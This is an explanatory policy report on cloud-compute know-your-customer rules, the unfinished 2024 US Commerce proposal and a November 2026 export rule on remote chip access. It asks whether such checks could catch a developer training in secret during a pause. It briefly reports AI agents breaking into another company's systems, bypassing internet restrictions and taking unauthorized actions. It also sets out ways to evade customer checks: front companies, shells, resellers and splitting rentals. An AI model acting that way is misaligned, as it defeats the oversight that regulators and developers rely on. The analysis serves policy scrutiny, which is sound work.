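# Know-your-customer rules for cloud compute and front companies renting GPUs

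## Renting computing power, and what a customer check would have to reveal

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud compute are laws and proposed laws that require companies that rent out computing power to establish who their customers are, before and while serving them. Banks have followed similar rules for decades. The US government took up the idea for cloud computing in 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks and then moving to new ones. In 2023 it added a second concern, that foreign customers might train large AI models on rented chips. The Department of Commerce then proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

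Outside that proposal, the same checks might help show whether an AI developer has kept a commitment to pause training. In 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training for safety reasons. A developer that has made such a commitment could stop work in its known data centers and continue on chips that a little-known company has rented for it. A rule requiring providers to identify their customers might expose this arrangement, but the rental market offers several ways for it to go undetected.

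### Training, inference and how to count them

AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, and data centers hold thousands of them. In training, the chips process large amounts of data and adjust the numbers that make up the model. In inference, they run the model to answer users. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The model produces its attempts through inference, so part of an RL run is inference.

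Providers commonly price chip time by the GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for a day uses 24,000 GPU-hours, and so does a customer who rents 100 chips for ten days. Regulators tend to count arithmetic operations instead. A compute threshold is the number of operations, usually summed over a whole training run, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

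If a customer rents N chips for t hours, and each chip can perform at most p operations per second, the customer can have performed no more than 3,600 × p × N × t operations. A provider can calculate this limit from its own bills, but the result leaves out any hours the customer bought from a competitor, or from the same provider under another name.

### Where developers get their chips

Few leading AI developers own most of the computing power they use. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, xAI was the only large stand-alone developer that did so before SpaceX acquired it, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably rely mostly on their parent companies' machines. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. In this kind of rental, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies processing,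 storage or networks, and the customer runs its own software on them. Some smaller AI companies buy chips for control or data privacy. A developer that trains on its own chips in its own building has no provider, so customer checks don't cover it.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That concentration helps a regulator, who could reach a large part of the market through a handful of compliance departments. But a developer with something to hide would look to the remaining 29 percent, which is still a large amount of compute. Epoch AI also points out that a great deal of the world's AI compute is not used by the top developers, so there is plenty of capacity where nobody expects to find them.

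Smaller GPU clouds, known in the trade as neoclouds, supply much of the computing power for rent. The largest, CoreWeave, is itself a big company, with 850 megawatts of active data center capacity by Epoch AI's count. Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and many others are smaller. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 GPU clouds and rated 84 of them. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* explains that these companies grew because the big clouds had secured most of the advanced chips, which left start-ups and research labs waiting. The neoclouds offered flexible contracts and faster access, which suit start-ups but would also suit a customer who wants to avoid questions.

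Some companies rent out capacity they do not own. A reseller rents from a provider and rents on to others, while a broker or marketplace matches buyers with other companies' machines. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, treats brokers, platforms and aggregators as a separate category in the GPU market. Nobody has a good census of these companies. ViaBandwidth (2026), a vendor directory, counted 588 GPU operators and classed 13 percent as resellers and 5 percent as marketplaces, but it could not yet classify another 18 percent. These are percentages of companies, so they don't measure how many chips pass through each kind.

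Reselling is also common among the largest companies, so finding a middleman is not unusual in itself. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. SpaceX now rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and to Google, which is itself one of the biggest cloud companies. Neoclouds often take space in other companies' buildings, as the Uptime Institute (2025) describes. One training job may therefore involve a landlord, a chip owner, a reseller and a user, each of whom may know only the next company in the chain.

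### What the provider knows

Customers at the low end of the market have to reveal very little to rent computing power. When the Department of Commerce asked in 2021 how American providers verified their customers, commenters said that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. Some commenters doubted that a legal duty to verify customers would change much, since capable hackers know how to get around identity checks.

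Those answers predate the rush for AI chips and concern cloud accounts in general. A customer who wants thousands of GPUs for months will presumably have to negotiate a contract, and the provider has good reason to check that the customer can pay. So the provider of a large cluster probably knows a company name, a signatory and a bank. These need not identify the party that will use the trained model, and the provider has little commercial reason to look further once it knows the customer can pay.

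The provider also knows how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. It may not know what is running on them, because under IaaS the customer controls the software. A provider may be able to infer from outside whether a cluster is training a model or serving users, but an invoice is not enough to tell.

KYC comes from the fight against money laundering. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 obliged banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. In 1989 the G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force, whose recommendations made customer identification an international standard. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 led to rules requiring every American bank to have a written customer identification program (CIP), with procedures for collecting a customer's name, address and identification number and for verifying the customer's identity. In 2016 the Treasury added a duty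 to identify the individuals who own or control corporate customers. The 2024 proposal for cloud providers would require each provider to have a CIP, a term it borrowed from the banking rules.

Know-your-customer rules were borrowed from banking, but a cloud provider may see less of what its customers do than a bank does. A bank sees the amount and destination of each payment, and it reports suspicious ones to a government office that can compare them with reports from other banks. Identifying customers is useful there because it tells the bank who is behind activity it can already see. A cloud provider that has verified a customer's passport may still know only that the customer kept 4,000 chips busy through March, not what the chips were used for.

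### Who stands behind a customer

A shell company is a registered company with little or no business of its own. Shells are legal and have ordinary uses, such as holding a single property. A front company deals on behalf of someone it does not name. It may be a shell or a working business with staff, an office and other clients.

A customer check also covers the company's beneficial owners and ultimate parent. The 2024 US proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the customer's chain of ownership.

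"Beneficial owner" and "ultimate parent" both refer to ownership or control, and the party behind a front may have neither. If a developer that has committed to stop training or scaling up for a time sets up a subsidiary to rent chips, an honest answer about the subsidiary's ultimate parent will expose the developer. But if the developer instead pays an independent software firm to rent the chips and run the job, the firm can truthfully name its founders as beneficial owners and itself as the ultimate parent. To catch this second arrangement, the provider would have to ask whose work the firm has been contracted to do.

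When a provider sells computing power through a reseller, its customer is the reseller, which may pass an identity check without the provider ever learning about the user. The Department of Commerce was particularly worried about foreign resellers because they "might not track identity".

### What a pause covers

Whether a hidden training run breaks a developer's promise to pause depends on what the developer promised to stop. It could promise to stop all training, or only runs above a compute threshold, only work on its most capable models, or only reinforcement learning. A narrower pause lets the developer continue more training openly, so an outsider can conclude less from learning that it is training something.

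OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were narrow. In July, its agents, AI systems that act on their own through software tools, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, which had already ended. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, added that the large run had restarted on August 28 and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Anthropic's pause was narrower still. It stopped training pre-release models in higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized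 actions* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. This time the pause covered training, evaluation and tool-using inference, but only for its most capable models, according to the company report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI itself would decide when to end the pause. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

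OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and announced this on October 23, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The length of the pause is unclear. OpenAI said it lasted 11 days, in a statement that The Tribune quoted in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That would mean it began on September 20, the day of the incident, but the Associated Press placed the decision to pause on or about Friday, September 25. Perhaps OpenAI counted from when it stopped the affected run and only later halted the others.

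Outsiders know of OpenAI's pauses mainly from the company's own statements, which also describe their scope and when they began and ended. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI trained in secret. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found security weaknesses, but they were reviewing safeguards, not checking whether a training run had stopped.

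A developer that honors a pause like these still uses an enormous amount of rented compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. (The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by their peak speed.) Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, and most of its research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A pause that covers only the biggest runs therefore leaves legitimate work for most of the machines, so a large rental bill does not show that a developer has broken the pause. OpenAI says it used more than 100,000 GPUs for its largest run so far, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra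 debuts* (2026). Even a hidden run of that size might not stand out against OpenAI's total.

### Four questions to put to any rule

To expose a paused developer, a customer check has to answer four separate questions. A rule can do well on one and fail another completely.

1. Does the rule bind the provider? It may apply only to providers of one nationality, only to foreign customers, or only to rentals above a certain size. An American developer that rents from an American neocloud could fall outside a rule written against foreign hackers, however strict its identity checks.

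2. Does it show who stands behind the customer? A verified company name is a start. The check also has to get through shells, resellers and independent firms working under contract, and it has to cope with customers who lie.

3. Does it show that training is under way? A developer under a narrow pause may rent chips for inference, or for small experiments, with a clear conscience. A strong answer about identity can partly make up for a weak one here, because a developer that conceals its name while renting invites suspicion whatever it runs. It is still only suspicion, since companies also hide projects from competitors.

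4. Does anyone compare the answer with the pause commitment? Customer records may never leave the provider, and an agency that collects them to catch hackers or enforce export controls has no particular reason to look up what a domestic developer has promised. Whoever makes the comparison also needs the exact terms of the pause, including its dates. An official who set rental records beside OpenAI's September announcement in the middle of October 2026 could have mistaken training that had properly resumed for a breach.

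## The 2024 US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

On January 29, 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a single rule to carry out two executive orders, which are directions from a president to federal agencies. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, on foreign hackers, on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. The Department never issued a final version of the rule, but the draft sets out in detail whom a cloud company would have to identify and how.

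### Two orders about foreigners

Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021), in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*, trace Order 13984 to the national emergency that Barack Obama declared in April 2015. A declared emergency lets a president use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives him wide control over transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In the order, Trump directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records on them. He also wanted the Secretary of Commerce to be able to restrict or forbid accounts linked to cyberattacks, a power called "special measures" in the order.

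The Department asked for public advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments. It published a draft more than two years later, after Biden's order had added two duties. Under section 4.2(c), providers would have to report foreigners who used their machines to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Under section 4.2(d), they would have to make their foreign resellers verify foreign users' identities.

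Neither order directed the Department to identify American customers, and a statute about foreign transactions would have been a poor basis for doing so. The plan therefore never covered an American developer that had promised to pause training.

### Which providers the rule would bind

The draft regulations apply to any "US person" that offers IaaS, including American companies that only resell it. They cover free trials, virtual servers and whole physical machines, with no minimum number of chips. The Department considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could use them too. An American neocloud with a few hundred GPUs would therefore have the same basic duties as Amazon.

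The term "US person" includes citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any entity formed under American law, including its foreign branches. It excludes foreign subsidiaries. Commenters had argued in 2021 that covering them would go beyond Trump's order, and the Department agreed.

A branch is part of the same legal company, while a subsidiary is a separate company, so an American provider that signs up its European customers through an Irish subsidiary might keep all of them outside the rule. The subsidiary might count as a foreign reseller of its parent's service, but the Department did not address that possibility. A foreign-owned GPU cloud with its machines abroad would have no duties under the rule unless it resold an American provider's capacity.

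### Opening an account

Each provider would need a written customer identification program with the contents set out in section 7.302 of the draft. The provider would first determine whether the applicant and all its beneficial owners are US persons. It would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to check any claim to be a US person.

How much the provider must collect from everybody at this stage is unclear, because the two halves of the document disagree. In the preamble, which explains the proposal but would not itself bind anyone, the Department of Commerce wrote that providers would collect a minimum set of data from all prospective customers:

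- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer uses the account

In the regulatory text, the same list applies only to foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For everyone else, the provider must collect enough information to establish that they are American, but it may decide what information to collect.

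A foreign company would have to give the provider every name under which it has done business, its principal place of business, the country whose laws it is organized under, the places from which it will use the service, and the names of its beneficial owners. It would also have to give payment details, including card numbers, account numbers and cryptocurrency wallets. The provider would log the date and time of each access. The Department left out national identification numbers after commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome.

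Under the proposal, once a provider has established that a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the remaining identification duties no longer apply to the account. The Department also asked whether providers should have to securely delete the data they had gathered on accounts that only US persons own and use.

This is the widest gap for anyone checking on a pause, because any company registered in an American state is a US person. A paused American developer could have a consultant in Ohio register a company that she alone owns and rent 2,000 GPUs through it. The provider would only have to confirm that she and her company are American. It would not have to ask whom she was working for or keep a record of her. According to the preamble, the provider would have to check again only if the company acquired a foreign beneficial owner or resold some of the capacity to a foreigner.

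### Verifying a foreign customer

The provider would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods, or both, as long as its procedures gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer really was. The Department wanted each provider to fit its procedures to its size, products and risks.

The provider finds out more about the individuals behind a corporate customer's account, including those who sign for it, only if the ordinary methods have failed or left the provider in doubt. A shell company whose papers raise no doubts might never face this further check.

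The Department expected identification, verification and recordkeeping to take an employee an average of 20 minutes per customer. In that time, a careful employee could look up a company in a public register and compare a passport with a face, but could not find out much about whose project the company is working on.

The program must specify when the provider will refuse or close an account if verification fails, and on what terms a customer may keep using an account in the meantime. Allowing continued use is in tension with the requirement to verify customers first. A provider could allow restricted or closely monitored use while it was still checking, and the Department asked for comments on whether providers should do so.

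The provider would keep its records for two years after the account closed or was last used. They would include copies or descriptions of the documents, the methods of verification, and an explanation of how the provider resolved any discrepancy. Two years is long enough to look back at a pause as short as OpenAI's in September 2026. But the records would stay with the provider, which would have to restrict access to them, so an investigator would need to know which provider to approach, and preferably which account to ask about.

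The Department itself would see a different set of information, in a certification that each provider would file every year. The form covers:

- the provider's methods of verifying customers
- its number of customers
- its foreign resellers
- the foreign accounts it has not managed to verify, with a plan for each
- the tools it uses to detect cyberattacks and large training runs

The provider would also attest, with the certification, that it had reviewed and updated its program. The Department could inspect the program, assess the provider's compliance and request an audit. None of this would give the Department a list of customers. Officials could use the certifications to compare how American cloud providers check identity, but they couldn't look up whether a particular company had rented GPUs.

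A provider that broke the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### Beneficial owners are people

Even where the full checks apply, the provider may end up with the wrong name. A beneficial owner is by definition an individual, so the provider does not have to record the customer's corporate parent.

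When a customer is a foreign subsidiary that a large AI developer owns outright, the cloud provider could comply with the proposed rule without recording the developer's name. If the developer has many shareholders, probably no individual holds 25 percent of the subsidiary, even indirectly. The provider would then rely on the test of "substantial control", which the Department did not define and on which it invited comments. The obvious candidate is the subsidiary's director, whose name and address the provider could record. In the November 2026 rule on remote access, by contrast, the Department considered where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

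Some of the other data might still reveal the developer's involvement. The provider would have a record if the payment came from the developer's bank account or its engineers logged in from its offices. A careful developer would avoid leaving these records by funding the subsidiary in advance and having the engineers connect through another company's network. The provider would also need a reason to check the payment and access data for a connection that its customer hadn't mentioned.

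### Resellers

American resellers count as providers and would need their own identification programs, though they could adopt the program of the company whose capacity they sell. The Department has less power over resellers abroad, so it planned to reach them through their American suppliers. A US provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program that met the same standards. The provider would file the reseller's certification each year and have ten days to produce the reseller's written program if the Department requested it.

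The preamble and the regulatory text also differ on what a provider must do when a foreign reseller neglects its customer identification program. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce wrote that a provider with evidence of such a failure must end the relationship within 30 calendar days. Under the regulatory text, a provider that receives the evidence must take steps to close the reseller's account, but the 30-day limit applies only if the provider knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing the relationship would increase the risk of cyberattacks.

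Thirty days is a reasonable time to unwind a contract, but a customer with 1,000 chips could use 720,000 GPU-hours for AI training in that period. The 30 days also don't begin until the provider receives evidence of the failure.

Foreign resellers would sort their customers by nationality, as American providers would. If an American front company rented American-owned chips through a reseller in Singapore, the reseller too would apparently stop checking it once satisfied that the company and its owners were American.

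The proposal may not cover every customer in a longer resale chain. In the preamble, a "foreign reseller" is a foreign person that has an account with a US provider and resells the service. A second company that rents capacity from this reseller and rents it out again has no account with the US provider. On this reading, the first reseller must verify the second company, but nobody has to verify the second company's customers. The Department may have intended a broader reading, since Order 13984 mentions sub-lessees, but it set out no procedure for passing the duty down the chain.

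The Commerce Department acknowledged that it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat that information as proprietary. The annual certifications would have given it its first list of them.

### Exemptions for providers that watch for abuse

A provider could ask the Secretary of Commerce to exempt it from the identification rules altogether. In return, it would run an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, approved by its board or a senior manager. Staff would list warning signs, or "red flags", check customers' accounts for them, and respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. Before deciding on an exemption, the Secretary would consult the heads of defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence, and consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared information through an industry consortium.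 A provider could seek the same exemption for one of its foreign resellers.

This exemption is sensible if the aim is to stop hackers, whose behavior may reveal more than their identity documents. It is less useful for enforcing a pause, because the draft defines a red flag as a sign of possible malicious cyber activity, and a company quietly training a model on rented chips need not show one. The listed red flags include suspicious identity documents, but a front company with real directors could use genuine ones. An exempt provider might therefore know less about its customers' identities than a provider that followed the ordinary rules. It would still have to report large training runs by foreigners, because the draft allows no exemption from that duty.

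### Reports on large training runs

The training report is the part of the proposal closest to a check on a pause. Under section 7.308, a provider must file one within 15 days when it has "knowledge" of a transaction, by or on behalf of a foreign person, that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so reinforcement learning counts.

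The Department borrowed its definition of knowledge from export-control law. The definition covers both what the provider actually knows and what it is aware is highly probable. Investigators may infer that awareness if the provider consciously disregarded facts or avoided learning them. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* that this includes willful blindness. If a foreign customer describes its planned model to a salesperson, the company can't avoid having knowledge of it by disregarding what the salesperson heard.

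The proposal is less clear about how hard a provider must look for these training runs when nobody tells it about them. The Department expected some effort, since providers would have to describe their procedures and tools for detecting the runs. But it set no standard for detection, so a provider that had seen only a reservation for chips could truthfully say it did not know what they were for.

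Four examples in the draft show how far the duty extends:

1. A foreign company contracts with an American provider to train a model that meets the technical conditions. The provider must report it.
2. An American cloud company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in computing credits. It must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits for such a model.
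3. An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign customer, but changes along the way give it reason to believe that the result will meet the conditions. The transaction becomes reportable at that point.
4. An American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in a building that belongs to someone else. The company that does the training must report it, not the landlord.

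The third example would be particularly useful during a pause, because a run that starts out small and permitted may grow into something else.

The regulatory text would require a more detailed report than the preamble suggests. From the preamble, one would expect only the customer's identifying details and the fact that a training run exists. Under the regulatory text, the provider would also estimate the number of operations, give the expected start and completion dates, identify the hardware, and describe how the customer protects the trained model from theft. It would list any incidents in the previous four years in which someone had gained unauthorized access to model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone checking whether a pause was being observed would want much the same facts, above all the size of the run and its dates. Foreign resellers would send equivalent reports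 to their American suppliers, which would have to forward them to the Department within 30 days of the transaction.

The draft sets no exact threshold for the models it covers. It describes them as having at least tens of billions of parameters and abilities that pose serious risks, and leaves the precise technical conditions to later notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models trained on a large cluster in a single data center. The Department suggested that its own conditions might include the amount of compute used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. A threshold based on pre-training compute could have missed a developer that continued reinforcement learning on a model it already had, which is the work that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer of 2026.

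The reporting requirement also covers only foreigners. If a paused American developer rented through a front company in Singapore, the provider would have to verify the company, record its owners and report any large training run it knew of. If the front company were in Delaware and had an American owner, the provider would have to do none of this. The proposal would have been more useful against a foreign developer that rented from American clouds, but that developer could also look for an American to front for it.

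### What the checks would cost

The Department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. For the lower figure, it assumed that there were no American resellers and counted only a core group of providers operating in the United States. The higher figure adds the 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, though the Department acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell cloud services. It had no data to narrow the range.

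Because of this uncertainty, the Department's cost estimates ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The Department spread one-time costs over ten years differently for each figure. The table uses a 7 percent discount rate throughout, so its low total is slightly higher.

| Annual cost to US companies | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
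| Developing an identification program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Running the program | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports on foreign resellers and customers | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The high total works out to about $93,000 per firm. A large GPU cloud could easily afford that, though a ten-person reseller might struggle. But the estimate assumes that each firm opens only 100 to 1,000 accounts covered by the rule each year. Even 1,000 looks low for the four companies that the Department says dominate the market.

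### Objections and replies

According to the Department of Commerce, commenters in 2021 generally supported verifying all prospective customers, which went further than the Department's later proposal. Most of them worried about the expense. In its 2024 comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called know-your-customer requirements costly and burdensome, especially for small businesses, and urged the government to revise or rescind Order 13984. The Department had already tried to address concerns about cost by letting providers design their own programs, letting resellers use those programs, and planning to allow a year for compliance.

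The Chamber also considered the checks ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale, similar to the doubts raised in 2021 about capable hackers. The Department only partly answered this objection. Its proposal would require periodic re-checking of customer information, and its exemption would reward the security practices that the Chamber preferred to identity checks. But the Department offered no evidence that verification stops capable attackers, and it admitted that it couldn't put a monetary value on the rule's benefits.

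The best reply is probably that the records help investigators afterward. A customer who gives a false name still leaves a payment record and a log of connections, and one of the draft's stated purposes is to help law enforcement obtain such records. But the objection is stronger for a pause than for hacking, because a developer that hires an independent firm doesn't need a false name.

Commenters wanted the rule to fit with European and Californian data protection law. The Department replied that its requirements were consistent with these laws, either because the laws did not protect the information or because exceptions applied, but it gave little analysis to support this. It proposed that providers protect the records with encryption or similar methods and limit access to people who needed them.

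Other commenters expected American companies to lose business because the special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. Under the draft, the Secretary would have to consider competitive harm before imposing a measure, and each measure would expire after a year unless renewed. These limits address the concern about special measures, but customers could also leave because of the identity checks, and those with something to hide would have the most reason to do so.

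In April 2024, the i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, joined other associations in asking Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to reconsider the whole proposal. The proposal mattered to the group's members because the Department's definition of IaaS covers not only rented GPUs but also content delivery networks, proxy services and the systems that translate web addresses into numerical ones. Agencies normally answer such comments when they issue a final rule, and the Department has not issued one.

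### What the 2025 revocation removed

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110, which had instructed the Department to require training reports and to make foreign resellers verify their customers. The revocation did not affect Trump's own Order 13984, which directs the Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers.

The effect on the draft is not clear-cut. Its formal statement of legal authority cites the emergency powers statute and Trump's 2021 order (Order 13984) but not Order 14110, although the section on the rule's purpose mentions both orders. The Department might therefore argue that it could still adopt the reseller checks, since the 2021 order describes foreign resellers as a problem and refers to sub-lessees. The training reports would be harder to defend, because the 2021 order contains no counterpart to them. They were also the only part of the proposal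 that would have shown the government when a training run started, how large it was and who was paying for it.

The proposal has been pending since the comment period closed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, gives its status as "processing consultation", the stage it reached on April 29, 2024. American cloud providers have no duties under the proposal. Any provider that asks foreign customers who owns them does so for commercial reasons or because of other laws, such as sanctions and export controls.

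## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

Chinese companies need a US license to buy the most advanced American AI chips, but until November 2026 they could apparently rent the same chips in other countries without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Department of Commerce, had advised that a company renting out computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user, as the law firm WilmerHale quotes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On this view, the owner of a chip in Malaysia exported nothing by renting it out, because the chip stayed in Malaysia. The US had held this position on cloud computing for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*.

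In October 2023, BIS restricted shipments of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not specify whether chips in a Malaysian data center were "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on them. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of AI chips, and data centers there sold computing power to customers in China (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

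### Earlier attempts to close the gap

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licenses for the weights of some advanced models and for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted destinations. It also included limited steps toward restricting cloud access, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026). Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That month BIS also published warning signs for companies dealing with IaaS providers, but these did not in themselves make it illegal to rent chips to an ordinary Chinese business.

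In January 2026, BIS set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. One requires the recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The condition applies only to chips that BIS has licensed for China, so it does not cover chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet. The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new bill had Senate sponsors from both parties but had not become law by November. If the Senate does not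 pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS also tried to clarify its existing rules. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, it confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. That requirement dates from November 2023, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But BIS (2026) added that, "until further notice", genuine data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

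### When chips need a license

BIS issued the further notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in November. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies as soon as the government publishes it, and the agency takes comments afterward. It took effect on November 19, 2026. The 60-day comment period ends on January 19, 2027, because the sixtieth day is a public holiday. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia.

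BIS regulates these rentals through its controls on chip exports. A company needs a license to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data center that gives companies from restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The restricted countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The same requirement applies to re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a foreign country. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

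BIS uses the last of these categories, transfers within a country, to regulate chips that have already left the United States. It treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer, even if nobody moves the chip. If a data center in Thailand bought its chips for Japanese customers and two years later wanted to rent a large block of them to a company in Shanghai, the operator would now need a license, whether or not it had imported the chips itself. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

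US export controls often exempt a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Companies cannot use this exemption to avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How many chips the threshold allows

BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. To calculate it, BIS multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, and takes the highest result. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in question.

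Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the news site TechCrunch arrived at a similar figure, about 750 H100s or H200s. Reaching the limit takes fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which comes to 36,000 TPP, so about 333 are enough.

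A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of a leading AI developer. Running at peak 16-bit speed for 90 days, it would perform about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Real training runs commonly achieve less than half of peak speed. The cluster would still be enough for many experiments, or for some further reinforcement learning on an existing model. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and says the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a license as a low-volume order.

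TPP measures how fast the chips can work, regardless of how long they run. A company from a restricted country could therefore rent 700 H100s for a year without reaching the threshold, while one that rented 800 for a month would exceed it despite using far fewer GPU-hours.

Splitting the chips between buildings may not avoid the threshold, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are separate sites that their operators have networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. WilmerHale says BIS counts the combined access that restricted-country companies receive at a site or group of linked sites. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would together take a data center over the limit.

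The company could still rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers. The sites would not count as linked if the company used them for separate experiments. They might if it connected them for a single training run, but each provider would see only its own 700 chips and would have to find out about the others.
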